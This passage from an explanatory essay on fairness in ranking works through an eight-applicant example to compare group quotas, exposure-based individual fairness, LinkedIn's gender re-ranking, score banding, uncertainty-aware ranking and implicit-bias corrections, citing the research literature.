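A quota based on residents accounts for women who never applied, perhaps because the advertisement or the firm's reputation put them off. But it can require more qualified women than there are. If the employer ranked 50 people, the quota would require 25 women, but only 20 are qualified.

Basing the quota on applicants avoids guessing who might have applied, but it makes the quota depend on people with no prospect of getting the job. If another 100 unqualified men applied, women would make up 20 percent of applicants, and their minimum in the first ten places would fall from three to two, even though neither the women nor their qualified competitors had changed. Pitoura and colleagues similarly object that this kind of parity can require a certain ratio of women even when few of the women are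 well qualified.

Basing the quota on qualified applicants avoids that objection, but someone has to define "qualified". If an employer required ten years of unbroken experience and this excluded more women than men, women's quota would shrink, and a ranking that met the smaller quota would still count as representative.

The choice of reference population can determine whether u5 or u6 ranks higher. If it includes all eight applicants, women are due half the places, and u6 moves above u5. If it includes only qualified applicants, defined as those scoring at least 0.70, it consists of four men and two women. Women are then due a third of the places, rounded down. Ranking by score already gives them that share in every prefix of the first six places, so u5 stays above u6.

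The candidates on a platform may not be representative of everyone who could do the job. In *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking*, Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2021) imagine ten eligible people in one group and five in another. All ten from the larger group join the platform, but only two from the smaller group do. A top six that represented everyone eligible would include two members of the smaller group. A top six that represents only the platform's members includes one, so the second person loses a place because others in the group didn't join. Correcting this requires knowing the make-up of the whole eligible population, which platforms usually don't know.

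*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes ranking a whole population from ranking a small selection of it, since the selection may have a very different mix of groups. It tests eleven fairness measures against thirteen desirable properties and finds that most satisfy only a few, especially when the whole population is ranked. A good result on one measure may therefore be weak evidence of fairness in a different setting.

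### LinkedIn's representative ranking

LinkedIn applied a prefix quota to its search tool for recruiters in 2018. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), written by three LinkedIn employees, describes how the company set the target. For each search, the target for women was their share of the members who met the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues treat those members as the qualified candidates. Any filter the recruiter adds can therefore change the target.

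A model scored the candidates, and a separate program then re-ranked them by gender. If p is a group's due share, the program was designed to keep the group's count in the first k places between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. At each place, it checked whether any group was about to fall below its minimum. If so, it took the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it took the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups still below their maximum. The method always meets the minimums for up to three groups but can fail with four or more.

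For the eight applicants, LinkedIn's rule gives the ranking u1, u3, u2, u6, u4, u7, u5, u8, the same as a rule requiring one woman in every two places. This ranking differs from the one under the employer's quota only at the top, where u3 ranks above u2 because LinkedIn's rule already requires a woman in the first two places.

To measure representation, Geyik and colleagues defined skew as

skew of group g at k = ln(share of g in the first k places / due share of g).

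A skew of zero means that the group has exactly its due share, and a negative skew means that it has less. In the ranking by score, women hold one of the first four places but are due two, so their skew is ln 0.5 = −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3 for a halved share, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, here also −0.69. Skew covers only one cut-off at a time, so the paper adds a measure that combines the differences between actual and due shares at every cut-off k, with more weight near the top. This measure can't show which group is under-represented.

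They tested the re-ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, saw the re-ranked lists.

| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent and accepted | baseline | no significant change (within 1%) |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77 percent of its due share, and −0.011 means about 99 percent. This improvement is unsurprising, since the program enforces the same shares that MinSkew is calculated from. The result for messages is more informative, because recruiters could have responded badly to the new order and apparently did not. But these figures are message totals, so they don't show whether women heard from more recruiters or whether more women were hired. LinkedIn then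 extended the re-ranking to all users of the tool worldwide. MIT Technology Review (2021) still described it as part of the system.

LinkedIn's later publications put more emphasis on equal treatment by its models. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate equal treatment by AI from equity in the product as a whole, and describe the two as commonly opposing interpretations of fairness. The company's models must provide equal treatment, while a separate product strategy is meant to address equity. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), LinkedIn's checks for equal treatment include predictive parity, which roughly means that the same score predicts the same outcome for members of different groups. The company looks for the causes of any disparity and explores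 remedies that don't use demographic data, which it uses only where it considers this justified.

LinkedIn introduced "diversity nudges" in 2022. Thier (2022) reported in *Corporate America is still too male* that these alert recruiters when search results are unbalanced by gender and suggest changes to the skills, locations or companies they have specified. The nudges are meant to change who is in the pool, whereas the re-ranking changes only the order of the candidates already in it.

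Behzad and colleagues audited the search tool from outside, repeating searches for a range of occupations on five consecutive days and inferring candidates' gender and race. They found minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches and gender disparities within the first 100 places. They never saw a diversity nudge. The gender disparities are hard to reconcile with a re-ranking that still works as it did in 2018, but errors in the inferred genders could explain some of them. The findings on race don't show whether the re-ranking has changed, because the 2018 system adjusted only for gender.

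It is unclear whether LinkedIn still re-ranks candidates by gender in 2026. Behzad and colleagues could only describe the rule as it stood in 2019, and they warn that the system may have changed since.

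## When both demands can be met, and when they cannot

Ranking the eight applicants by score fails both demands, but some changes to the ranking help with both. The table compares four ways of dividing the same total exposure of 3.95.

| Rule | Women's share of exposure | u5's exposure | u6's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | 38.1% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Prefix quota from k = 3 | 40.5% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
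| Exposure proportional to individual score | 45.5% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Parity by headcount | 50.0% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Under parity by headcount, each gender gets half of the exposure, and its members share that half in proportion to their scores. Like the proportional rule, this one needs a lottery or a series of rankings.

Giving exposure in proportion to score raises the women's share more than the quota does, even though it takes no account of gender. The women's average score is 0.72, which is 17 percent below the men's 0.86. In score order, their average exposure is 39 percent below the men's, because the top places get so much of the attention. Proportional exposure reduces this difference to 17 percent. That closes about three fifths of the distance between the women's share in score order and an equal share, and the remaining distance is due to the difference in scores.

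Equity between individuals can also move a ranking away from parity. Suppose u1 and u3 swapped scores, so that a woman had 0.97 and a man had 0.89. Score order would then give women 50.7 percent of the exposure, because a woman would rank first. Proportionality would reduce their share to 46.8 percent.

### Groups with different average scores

The conflict between the two demands follows from a short calculation. Let N people share a total exposure of E, and let each group's share match its headcount, so that a group of n people gets E × n / N. If the group's average score is m, its scores add up to n × m. Dividing the group's exposure in proportion to score then gives a member who scored s

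exposure = s × (E × n / N) / (n × m) = s × E / (N × m).

The size of the group cancels out, leaving its average score. Two people with the same score, in groups with averages m₁ and m₂, get exposure in the ratio m₂ to m₁, so their exposure is equal only if the averages are equal.

Here a woman would get 1.2 times as much exposure as a man with the same score. u5 would get 0.42, although he scored 0.01 more than u6, who would get 0.50. Even u8, who scored 0.62, would get slightly more exposure than u5, at 0.43.

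Dividing exposure within each gender by a different formula would not remove the conflict. If the best man is paired with the best woman, the second-best man with the second-best woman, and so on, the man has the higher score in all four pairs: 0.97 against 0.89, 0.93 against 0.72, 0.81 against 0.64 and 0.73 against 0.62. If exposure depends only on score and rises with it, the man in each pair gets more, so men get more on average. To reach parity, the employer has to take gender into account or stop giving higher scores more exposure. Drawing the whole order at random is one way to do the second, and it gives each gender half the exposure.

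Both demands can sometimes be met even when the groups' average scores differ. In the variant where a woman scored 0.97, the men still have the higher average, but score order gives women slightly more than half of the exposure and the proportional lottery gives them slightly less than half. Using score order for 82 percent of searches and the lottery for the rest would give women exactly half, without anyone looking at gender.

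*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about predictions. If a model's predictions differ between groups, the smallest adjustment that removes the difference has to depend on group, so two people with the same prediction can then receive different results. A larger adjustment need not depend on group, since replacing every prediction with the same constant would also remove the difference. In a ranking, the bonus of 0.08 for women is an adjustment that depends on group. A woman and a man who both scored 0.73 would be ranked on scores of 0.81 and 0.73.

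In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) work out how much the compatibility of the two demands depends on the strictness of individual fairness. They also study predictions, which they adjust after a model has made them, and they measure the loss from an adjustment as the average squared error. They exclude constant and random predictions, which satisfy both demands but are useless.

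The strict version, which generalises the similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues, lets two people's results differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Two people with the same prediction are at distance zero, so they must get the same result whatever their groups. Xu and Strohmer prove, under mild assumptions, that this rules out the most accurate way of reaching parity unless the predictions already satisfied parity. It also rules out the most accurate way of moving only partway to parity, because even a smaller bonus for women gives a man and a woman with the same score different results.

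The looser version requires only that people closer than some ε get results that differ by less than some δ, so people with identical predictions can get slightly different results. Depending on ε and δ, this can be compatible with full parity. Where it isn't, Xu and Strohmer show that it is still possible to move partway toward parity as long as ε is smaller than δ.

Their theorems do not cover exposure directly, but the eight applicants show the same pattern. Suppose scores within 0.05 of each other count as close. Under parity by headcount, the largest difference in exposure between close scorers is 0.079, between u2 and u3, so an employer who tolerates differences of up to 0.08 can have full parity. An employer who tolerates exposure differences of only up to 0.05 can go about two thirds of the way from the proportional rule to parity, which gives women 48.6 percent of the exposure.

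### When similar treatment guarantees parity

Fairness to individuals also limits how unequally a procedure can treat groups. Dwork and colleagues calculate that limit using the earthmover distance. If each group is imagined as a pile of earth spread along the scale of scores, this is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, under any procedure that meets their similarity condition, the average chances of two groups can differ by at most the earthmover distance between the groups' distributions. They also prove that some procedure meeting the condition reaches this limit, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. Similar treatment therefore guarantees near-parity only when the two groups have similar distributions.

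The eight applicants form four pairs of one man and one woman, whose scores differ by 0.08, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11, or 0.14 on average. If d is the difference in score, men's average chance of an interview can be at most 14 percentage points higher than women's. The interview lottery that gives u1 a 68 percent chance and u8 a 33 percent chance reaches this limit, with averages of 57 percent for men and 43 percent for women. If the employer scaled d so that a score difference of 0.35 counted as a distance of 1, the limit would rise to 41 points.

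The condition limits the difference in expected exposure between two people to 0.68 times their distance. By the same reasoning, the average exposure of men and women can differ by at most 0.10, so women receive at least 45.1 percent of the total, compared with 38.1 percent when people are ranked by score.

When groups are far apart, a procedure can still treat them equally, but it may have to give up most of its usefulness. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender that advertises two loans, a good one and a worse one. Their figures for a population of 1,000 work out as follows.

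| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lower credit scores | 90 | 90 |
| Higher credit scores | 10 | 810 |

People in the same row are very similar to each other and very different from people in the other row. The lender can therefore show the good loan only to the higher scorers without treating similar people differently, but the loan then reaches 90 percent of the majority and 10 percent of the minority. To reach parity, the lender would also have to show it to most of the 90 minority members with lower scores. The 90 majority members with lower scores are similar to them, so they would have to see it too. Nearly everyone would then have to get the same mix of advertisements.

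Ignoring parity is also dangerous. A lender who wanted no minority customers could replace the worse advertisement with a hostile one that drives away 90 percent of the minority and only 10 percent of the majority, again without treating similar people differently.

Dwork and colleagues propose to keep parity, keep the similarity condition within each group, and relax it between groups. Their method assigns each minority member a lottery over majority members, chosen to keep the overall distance between matched people as small as possible. The minority member then gets the treatment that the majority member drawn in the lottery would get. On average, the method violates the similarity condition between groups by no more than the distance between matched people. Applied to the job applicants, it would let u5 complain about being treated very differently from u4, and u6 about being treated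 very differently from u7, but u5 and u6 could not insist on the same treatment as each other.

They also mention changing d itself, for people who believe that present scores understate what members of a disadvantaged group could do.

### Two theorems in opposite directions

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that individual unfairness puts a ceiling on group unfairness. For each person, take the gap between their share of attention and their share of relevance. A group's attention is the average of its members' attention, and its relevance is the average of their relevance. In the simplest case, the group's gap is then the average of its members' gaps, with surpluses and shortages partly cancelling out. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so

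largest group gap ≤ largest individual gap.

The paper extends this to measures that compare the whole distribution of a person's attention over time. When the eight applicants are ranked by score, the largest individual gap is u1's surplus of 0.099, while the gap for each gender is 0.019. If every individual gap were zero, the group gaps would be zero too.

But in this theorem, a group's target is its members' average relevance, so it is proportional to merit. With no gaps, women would have 45.5 percent of the exposure, 4.5 points short of parity by headcount. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that individual fairness will give women half of the exposure.

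The inequality does not hold in reverse. The lottery that gives each gender exposure in proportion to its total score leaves no group gap, but u1 still comes first in 64 percent of draws and has a surplus of 0.066.

Reducing individual unfairness lowers the maximum possible group unfairness, but actual group unfairness can still rise. On RateMDs profiles of doctors, the method that cut the largest individual gap by 70 percent also cut the largest group gap by 62 percent. On an artificial dataset of 200 people, it cut the largest individual gap by 62 percent, but the largest group gap grew by 36 percent. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge such cases, but they also write that improving individual fairness does no harm to group fairness, which is too strong a claim given their own results.

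Saxena and colleagues prove the opposite implication, that a ranking fair to groups is also fair to individuals. The result depends on an unusual definition of individual fairness. They construct a representative ranking of everyone eligible, in which each group has its due share of every prefix. A platform is unfair to anyone who is in the top k of this ranking but not in the top k on the platform.

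Suppose the eight applicants are the only eligible people and the employer reads four applications. A representative ranking by LinkedIn's rule has u1, u3, u2 and u6 in the first four places. u4 scored 0.09 more than u6 but has no complaint under this definition, because the representative ranking puts him fifth. Ranking by score would be unfair to u6 as an individual under the same definition. Group fairness implies this definition because the definition already contains the group's share. The implication therefore doesn't show that proportional representation treats people with similar scores similarly.

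The proof also assumes that the members of each group stay in order of score. The paper's definition of group fairness doesn't require this, because it only counts members. A top four of u1, u2, u3 and u8 contains the required two women, but it leaves out u6, a woman who scored 0.10 more than u8. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm could do this maliciously, picking weak members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify excluding the group later.

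Saxena and colleagues also prove that individual fairness, as they define it, does not imply group fairness. If the best members of a group never joined the platform, the platform has not treated any of its users unfairly, but the group still falls short of its share. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that individual fairness does imply group fairness, but the two results are compatible because the papers define these terms differently.

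### How far a quota can push someone down

If ranking by score already meets a group constraint, nobody has to move. Otherwise, somebody has to drop below their place in the score order, and one can ask how far. García-Soriano and Bonchi's observation that imposing a group constraint always introduces some unfairness to individuals applies only in the second case.

*On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures the drop as a multiple of a person's place in score order. A re-ranking has an underranking of γ if nobody ends up further down than γ times their original place. Under the employer's quota, u4 drops from fourth place to fifth, a factor of 1.25, and u5 drops from fifth to seventh, a factor of 1.4. No list that meets this quota can have an underranking below 1.4. At most three of the first six places can go to men, so one man has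 to be seventh or lower, and the factor is smallest when that man is u5.

Gorantla and colleagues prove that some pools force a much larger drop. Imagine two groups of n people each, in which every member of group A scored higher than every member of group B. The employer divides the list into blocks and allows group A at most half of the places in each block. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that nobody ends up further down than γ times their original place.
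2. The members of A started in places 1 to n, so all n of them must still be within the first γn places.
3. The cap allows A at most half of those places, which is γn / 2.
4. So n can be no larger than γn / 2, and γ must be at least 2.

Someone in group A therefore drops to at least twice their original place. The third step assumes that the first γn places form whole blocks. If they don't, rounding can bring the factor slightly below 2. For example, with 100 people in each group and blocks of ten, the first 190 places can hold only 95 members of A. The 96th member must be in place 191 or later, which is at least about 1.99 times their original place.

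If the cap is c instead of a half, the same steps show that γ must be at least 1/c. A minimum for everyone else has the same effect as an explicit cap.

| Minimum for everyone else in each block | Places left for the top-scoring group | Smallest possible γ in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Requiring exact proportions could push high-scoring members of a small minority far down the ranking. Suppose the minority's members make up a tenth of the applicants and have the highest scores, and the employer wants every block of ten places to match the pool exactly. Each block then has room for only one of them, so the second-best applicant overall can rank no higher than eleventh, and the twentieth-best no higher than 191st. A rule that only guaranteed the minority at least a tenth of the places would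 not have this effect.

These limits are also achievable. With two groups and a cap of a half for each, the employer can alternate between them, taking the best remaining member each time. The tenth-best member of either group started no earlier than place 10 and now lands no later than place 20. The same reasoning applies to every other member, so nobody drops to more than twice their original place.

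Gorantla and colleagues give a general algorithm for quotas with some slack between the minimum and the maximum. Suppose that each of two groups must have between four and six places in every block of ten. The algorithm first spreads out the score order, putting the first six people in the first block, the next six in the second, and so on, with four empty places in each block. This moves nobody below 10/6 times their original place. Then, working from the top, it fills each gap with the next person below whose group is short of its minimum or, once the minimums are met, still under its maximum. This step only moves people up, so the final factor is at most 1.67, the limit in the table. The exact guarantee applies to quotas for separate blocks, and the guarantees are somewhat weaker for a quota on every run of ten consecutive places.

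One person can drop far down the ranking even when the reader loses little, and Gorantla and colleagues consider a limit on the worst case more appropriate than an average for recruitment and school admissions. However, their measure counts places, and drops by the same factor can reduce exposure by very different amounts. Moving from first place to second and moving from 100th to 200th both double a person's rank number, but on the standard curve the first move reduces their exposure by 37 percent and the second by 13 percent. If the employer stops reading after 100 applications, a person who moves from 100th to 200th loses all their exposure.

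### Measures that give different answers

If group fairness and individual fairness usually went together, a company could check one and infer the other. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in recommender systems, which suggest films, music or jobs. They asked four language models for recommendations on three datasets, with and without each user's personal characteristics in the prompt. They then ordered the eight resulting systems from fairest to least fair by various measures of group and individual fairness.

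No measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the systems in the same order as any measure of group fairness. Two orders counted as equivalent if their correlation was at least 0.9, where 1 means they are identical. The group measure that agreed most reliably with any individual measure had correlations of only 0.64 to 0.79. But by two of the measures, including the Gini index of inequality, the system that was fairest to groups was also fairest to individuals in each dataset.

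Systems that treated groups almost equally could still serve individuals very unequally. For one model's film recommendations, the Gini index, which is 0 under perfect equality, was 0.13 between twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individual users. Only 38 percent of users received even one suitable film, but the average quality was similar across groups, so the group averages did not show the differences among their members.

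These results concern the users who receive recommendations, not the people a system ranks. Individual fairness here means equally good recommendations for every user, whereas a job applicant wants exposure that fits their score. Rampisela and colleagues expect similar findings for recommended items, but they did not test this. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) includes the same study as a chapter, so it does not add independent evidence.

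The eight applicants do show that the two kinds of measure can give conflicting results when people are ranked. By women's share of exposure, the lottery for equal average exposure is the best of the rules considered here and score order is the worst. But the lottery has a slightly larger total gap between attention and relevance than score order, 0.24 against 0.22, because it moves much of the surplus attention from u1 to u3. The employer's quota gives women more exposure than score order does but leaves the total gap at 0.22, because u1 and u2 keep the top two places and all of the surplus.

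## What a difference in scores shows

u5 scored 0.01 more than u6, but if both were assessed again, u6 might well come out ahead. Psychologists who design hiring tests measure this kind of fluctuation and express it as a reliability between 0 and 1. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, with the rest due to measurement error. An employer who knows it can work out how far apart two scores must be before the gap means much.

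### Score bands

If scores have a standard deviation of SD and a reliability of r, the error in one person's score has a typical size of SD × √(1 − r). The gap between two people contains two such errors, so its standard error is

SD × √(2(1 − r)).

If a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 4.5 points. Two people of equal ability would score more than about 8.8 points apart (1.96 standard errors) only 5 percent of the time. By the usual statistical convention, a smaller gap is not significant. Score banding treats everyone within about 8.8 points of the top score as tied.

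The eight applicants' scores have an SD of about 0.13. If their reliability is 0.9, a band is 0.114 wide. Starting from the top, the employer gets three bands: u1 to u3, u4 to u6, and u7 with u8. Randomizing the order within each band would settle u2's complaint against u1. It would also raise the women's share of exposure from 38.1 to 44.3 percent without anyone looking at gender. But u3's expected exposure would be 0.71 and u4's only 0.39, although their scores differ by only 0.08.

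Moving the boundaries would only shift this problem to other people, because similarity in this sense is not transitive. u1 doesn't differ significantly from u3, nor u3 from u4, u4 from u5, or u5 from u8. But u1, at the top of the list, and u8, at the bottom, are 0.35 apart, three times the width of a band.

A sliding band avoids fixed boundaries by moving down whenever the top scorer leaves it. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), notes that only sliding bands with a preference for minority applicants come close to equalising selection rates between groups. If the employer used one and always took a woman first when the band contained one, the order would be

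u3, u1, u2, u6, u4, u7, u8, u5.

Women would then have 53.6 percent of the exposure. u5 would drop from fifth place to last because whenever he was in the band with a woman, she was placed ahead of him. He would rank below u8, who scored 0.11 less.

Gottfredson objects that banding treats scores as equal merely because a difference between them hasn't been proven. The higher scorer is still more likely to be the better worker, and an employer with many posts to fill does best by always choosing the higher scorer. The width of a band also depends on an arbitrary choice of confidence level. For the Wonderlic, a widely used test with a reliability of 0.88, the band is 0.81, 0.96 or 1.26 standard deviations wide at 90, 95 or 99 percent confidence. At 95 percent, a person at the 50th percentile would tie with one close to the 84th. Less reliable tests also produce wider bands, so an employer who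 wanted more ties would have a reason to use a less reliable test.

The first objection is right about the probabilities. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, someone ahead by the full width of a band has a 97 percent chance of being truly better. Among the eight applicants, u4 has a 93 percent chance of being better than u6, and u5 has a 56 percent chance. Banding treats both pairs as tied, although the evidence is strong for u4 and very weak for u5.

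*Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses measurement error without dividing scores into bands. Its method favours documents free of gender stereotypes by raising their scores by a chosen number of standard errors and lowering the other documents' scores by the same number, so documents swap places only where their scores are uncertain. This differs from a fixed bonus only when some scores are more uncertain than others. For the eight applicants, whose scores are equally uncertain, one standard error in each direction gives women a fixed bonus of 0.08.

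### Ranking under uncertain merit

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, build a definition of fairness directly on such probabilities. They distinguish merit, such as future performance in the job, from the evidence for it, such as grades and test scores. The evidence gives each person some probability of being among the k best. A ranking method is φ-fair if, for every person x and every k,

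chance that x is placed in the first k ≥ φ × probability that x is among the k best.

The employer or a regulator chooses φ between 0 and 1.

Suppose u5 and u6 are competing for one interview, and the man has a 56 percent chance of being the better candidate. With φ = 1, he must get the interview 56 percent of the time and the woman 44 percent. With φ = 0.5, she must get it at least 22 percent of the time, and an employer who wants the best expected candidate will give it to him the other 78 percent. With φ = 0, he can always get it. Ranking by score always gives it to him, even when the evidence that he is better is weak.

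The probabilities are 74 percent for u1 and 26 percent for u2. Equity of attention would put u1 first in about 55 of every 100 searches. The two rules differ because Singh and colleagues consider only who is better, not by how much. They therefore don't have to decide where the scale of merit starts, since subtracting 0.5 from every score would change nothing. Under their rule, u2 has a complaint only if the scores are in doubt. If a perfect test put him 0.04 behind, u1 could come first every time. Anyone who thinks that near-equals deserve near-equal attention even when their order is certain has to reject this definition.

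Ignoring the size of differences can also lead to much worse recommendations. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that has identified one excellent candidate from the majority group. One minority candidate is very slightly better, but the portal can't tell which one, and all the other minority candidates are unsuitable. If there are 100 minority candidates, a fully fair portal has to recommend each of them 1 percent of the time and never recommend the known candidate. Its recommendation would then be unsuitable 99 times in 100. The paper uses the example to show that fairness gives the portal a strong incentive to learn more about minority candidates, but employers would receive these poor recommendations until it did.

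Full fairness is easy to achieve in practice. A program draws one plausible merit for each person from the range that the evidence allows, ranks people by the drawn merits, and repeats the draw for each new list. For φ below 1, a linear program finds the most useful lottery that meets the fairness requirement. In tests on film ratings, full fairness lowered a standard measure of list quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent under extreme conditions. Singh and colleagues also ran a paper recommender at a 2020 conference, where half of its users got lists adjusted for fairness, and they again describe the loss as small. These results provide little evidence of what an employer would accept, because a poor hire does far more harm than a poor film recommendation.

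Under this definition, much of the argument about fairness also becomes an argument about how to estimate the probabilities, because a biased estimate would still produce a biased ranking. If rich applicants have higher grades because they had tutors, Singh and colleagues want the admissions officer to account for this in the estimate of merit, where others can check it, instead of subtracting points afterwards.

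### When scores predict one group less well

Ranking people by accurate probabilities can still exclude a group. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) describes a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college's model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90 percent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 percent chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10 percent chance. These figures are correct on average, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But staff who read applications in score order fill all the places before they reach any minority applicants.

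Scores can be more uncertain for one group than for another, which Rastogi and Joachims call disparate uncertainty. This can happen because a group is small and supplies little data, or because its members lack a particular kind of evidence, such as advanced courses that their schools don't offer.

Their remedy, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, requires that for every k the first k places contain the same expected fraction of each group's qualified members:

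expected qualified members of A in the first k / all expected qualified members of A = the same ratio for B.

To build the list, a program sorts each group by score. It then fills the places from the top, each time taking the next person from whichever group leaves the two fractions closest together. The condition applies to both groups in the same way, so nobody has to declare one of them disadvantaged.

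In the college example, minority applicants are a sixth of all applicants and about a sixth of the qualified ones. Proportion by headcount gives them a sixth of the applications that staff read, whereas Equal-Opportunity Ranking gives them about a sixth of the qualified applicants that staff find. The table shows the results of each rule if staff read until they have found 500 qualified applicants.

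| Rule | Applications read | Qualified majority applicants found | Qualified minority applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | 556 | 500 of 990 (51%) | 0 of 200 |
| Proportion by headcount | 652 | 489 of 990 (49%) | 11 of 200 (5%) |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,303 | 416 of 990 (42%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

Equal-Opportunity Ranking more than doubles the number of applications staff have to read, because they must open ten minority applications to find one qualified person. Rastogi and Joachims prove that their method comes close to the most efficient ranking that meets their condition, but it can still be much less efficient than ranking by score. The extra reading has the added benefit of producing data about the group whose qualifications the model predicts least well.

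If each score is the probability of being qualified, Equal-Opportunity Ranking puts the eight applicants in the same order as LinkedIn's rule, except that u8 and u5 swap the last two places.

Rastogi and Joachims compared several methods in simulations with about 30 people in each group. The table gives their results when the scores were very informative about one group but not about the other. Unfairness is the gap between the two fractions, added up over all places. Effectiveness is how much better a method is than a random order at finding qualified people early.

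| Method | Unfairness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Score order | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| *FA\*IR*, the test that allows for chance | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Lottery over plausible merits | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Proportion by headcount | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.1 | 10.4 |

The method minimises unfairness, so it was expected to do well on that measure, but it was also slightly more effective than headcount. When the scores were informative about both groups, it was almost as effective as score order. It also kept the gap near zero on 2018 US census records, where a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 and the researchers checked the ranking against actual incomes.

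The method assumes that the probabilities are correct on average within each group, and that human readers always recognise a qualified applicant when they open the application. If readers underrate minority applicants, moving those applicants up the list may not get them admitted.

### Scores that understate a group's merit

Scores can also be wrong in one direction for a whole group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model this to study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. The rule takes its name from a policy of the National Football League in the United States. Critics say that it leads to weaker shortlists. In the model, an evaluator sees the true score of everyone in the favoured group, but for the other group sees only

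observed score = β × true score, with β between 0 and 1.

If women's scores are understated by a fifth, β is 0.8, and u6's score of 0.72 corresponds to a true score of 0.90. She is then a much better candidate than u5, whose true score is 0.73. By true score the order is u3, u1, u2, u6, u4, u7, u8, u5, the same as under the sliding band with a preference for women. (u3's true score is 1.11, so the scores can no longer be probabilities.) A woman and a man who both score 0.72 are not equally good, and treating them alike would be unfair to her. A ranking that treats equally good candidates alike has to treat women's and men's scores differently.

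Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when the Rooney Rule raises the true quality of a shortlist. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the model to rankings. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The bias multiplies every score in a group by the same β, so the order within the group is still correct. Only the way the two groups are merged is wrong.
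2. For any set of true scores, there are minimum numbers for each prefix that restore the best ranking, whatever β is.
3. Setting those minimums exactly requires knowing the true scores. But if both groups' true scores come from the same distribution, the expected number of members of a group in the first k places is k times the group's share of the pool.
4. A quota in proportion to headcount therefore comes close to the best ranking, and the employer doesn't need to know how large the bias is.

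Celis and colleagues prove the last step for long lists with true scores spread evenly over a range, but it works less well for eight people. With β at 0.8, the reader loses 2.4 percent of the list's true usefulness when people are ranked by observed score. The employer's prefix quota recovers about an eighth of this loss, and LinkedIn's rule recovers about two fifths. Most of the loss occurs in first place, and neither rule puts u3 there.

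They also tested quotas on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which 384,977 students took. In one simulation, they treated the exam scores as true, shrank the women's scores by a half or three quarters, and ranked the top 100 of 1,000 candidates. Quotas up to the women's share of the pool improved the true quality of the list, and the best quota brought it close to the optimum. In another, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability and that this explained the whole gap between the average scores of 21 for women and 31 for men. Reserving between 11 and 19.4 percent of 10,000 places for women then raised the average true quality of those admitted. Because both simulations assume the bias that the quota is meant to correct, they show that quotas work if the bias has this form, but not that the exam is biased.

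If the scores are accurate, the same quota lowers the quality of the list whenever it changes who is listed, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. For the eight applicants, correcting for a bias that doesn't exist would reduce the list's value to the reader by 1.3 percent. u5 would lose more, 18 percent of his exposure. If the bias is real but affects some women more than others, the order among the women is also wrong, and a quota can't correct that.

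Because nobody observes β, Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, estimate it by assuming that both groups' true scores come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the whole difference between the average scores of the men and women among the eight applicants is error, and the women's scores are 17 percent too low. Correcting them raises the share of exposure the women are due by merit from 45.5 percent to 50 percent, which is their share by headcount. Vardasbi and colleagues consider this a defect, because it turns a rule about merit into a rule about equal shares. They reduce it by estimating one β from many searches together, so that the correction can preserve a real difference in a single search. But their method still assumes that there is no real difference overall.

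In this model, the dispute between shares by merit and shares by headcount is therefore about how much of the average difference in scores is real. An employer can't tell from the scores alone and needs another measure of merit, such as job performance, which it has to trust.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) on a large scale to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. In the early 1980s, the service introduced within-group scoring, which replaced each raw score with the person's percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or all other workers).

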